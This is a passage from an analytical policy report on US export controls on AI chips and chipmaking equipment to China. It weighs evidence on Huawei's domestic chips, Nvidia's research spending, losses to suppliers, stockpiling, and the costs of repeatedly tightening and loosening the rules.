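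But China was already pursuing this goal before the bans. Huawei announced its Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put it on the Entity List. China's support for domestic chips has since grown much larger. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that China intends to use domestic chips for 80 per cent of a national network of data centres. Controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but the government would have pushed them to do so anyway.

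Chinese developers also still depend on American technology despite the restrictions. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027, including rented and smuggled chips. Many Chinese companies still train their models with CUDA, Nvidia's software. DeepSeek is trying to stop using CUDA and plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips in 2027.

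Even if sales did keep China dependent on American chips, the United States might not gain much influence. A supplier has influence only if the buyer believes that supplies could stop, and that belief gives the buyer a reason to look for alternatives. American officials used the H20 in trade talks in 2025. By September 2026, according to Chan in The Korea Times, Beijing had become confident enough in its own chips to worry less about the existing controls.

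There is little sign that lost Chinese sales have reduced Nvidia's research. The company spent $7.3 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $12.9 billion two years later, while American chip rules tightened. Demand elsewhere was so strong that Nvidia could sell nearly everything its suppliers could make. Lost Chinese sales would be more likely to reduce research in a weaker market, or at a company that could not easily replace its Chinese customers.

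### Effects on suppliers and investment

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put under export controls with similar companies, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than the market would predict. The average loss in market value was $857 million and the total about $130 billion. Afterwards the suppliers also earned less profit, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people.

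The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers moved their business to the United States or its allies. These results make the cost to suppliers hard to dismiss. But the share price losses partly reflect what investors expected at the time. The study also mainly covers controls on named customers, so its results apply less to limits on fast AI chips, which Nvidia could sell elsewhere. It does not measure the benefits to security.

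Research on investment screening uses similar comparisons. Godsell, Lel and Miller's *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (2023) compares American companies in industries that the 2007 screening law (FINSA) treated as sensitive with companies in other industries. It finds that foreign takeovers became less common in the sensitive group. Comparing industries helps separate the law's effect from that of the financial crisis, which began at about the same time and reduced takeovers everywhere. Eichenauer and Wang's *Mild Deglobalization* follows the introduction of screening across many countries and finds a modest fall in cross-border acquisitions in the affected sectors.

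Since governments reject very few deals, most of this decline probably comes from investors who withdraw or never apply. Neither study can show how many of the missing deals would have been dangerous. Both concern acquisitions, so they do not measure the effects of the American rules on investment in Chinese AI companies.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

American controls, Chinese subsidies and Chinese import limits have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips at the same time. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese state support for everything from chips to applications, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. When Huawei's market share rises, researchers cannot observe what would have happened without American controls. They can study differences between companies, as Crosignani and colleagues did, but the largest questions concern the country as a whole.

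Several changes also ended too soon for their effects to be measured. The H20 licence requirement stopped sales for about three months before the government promised licences, and the affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to produce. At that pace, even if Huawei had started making extra chips on the day H20 sales stopped, it could not have finished any within those three months. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there are no results to study.

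Stockpiles delay the effects even of controls that stay in place. Huawei was still using foreign HBM in 2026, two years after BIS restricted it. Its output in 2025 therefore made the control look like a failure, but the control can't be properly judged until the stockpile runs out.

The clearest effect comes from the Dutch government keeping ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, a control that no government has reversed. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, now fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030. SMIC might have trailed TSMC even with the machines, as Intel and Samsung have. But without them, it needs more production steps to make denser chips, which raises costs.

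### What frequent reversal costs

The evidence for stockpiling is strong. Besides the HBM purchases, Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). But buyers stockpile because they expect a tighter rule, and they would also do so before a permanent rule announced long in advance. Reversals make the problem worse if a period of loosening gives buyers another chance to stock up before the next ban. Beijing's own limits largely prevented such stockpiling of the H200.

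Reliable figures on how the reversals affected business planning come from one company, Nvidia. It wrote off about $4.5 billion over the H20 in 2025 and another $400 million over unsold H200s in the first half of 2026. It could easily afford both, but smaller companies may be more exposed. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro told customers in South-East Asia after the November 2026 rule that they could not ship servers already on order, some data-centre operators tried to sell their chips, and banks put loans on hold. These reports are recent and mostly second-hand, and a permanent rule would have caused some of the same losses. No study has separated the losses caused by uncertainty from those caused by the restrictions themselves.

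Esposito and Sergi also argue that every reversal makes the United States a less credible supplier and encourages China to become self-sufficient. This is plausible and consistent with TrendForce's forecasts. In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and by August it expected nearly 90 per cent. But Beijing's import limits alone could explain the higher forecast.

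The evidence on allied cooperation is the thinnest. Esposito and Sergi point out that the administration was loosening chip sales while members of Congress wanted Japan and the Netherlands to tighten controls on equipment. An ally asked to give up sales to China can reasonably object that Nvidia is allowed to sell there. But the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 survived the American reversals of 2025. Both governments also had their own reasons to hesitate over further restrictions, because ASML and Tokyo Electron earn a large part of their revenue in China.
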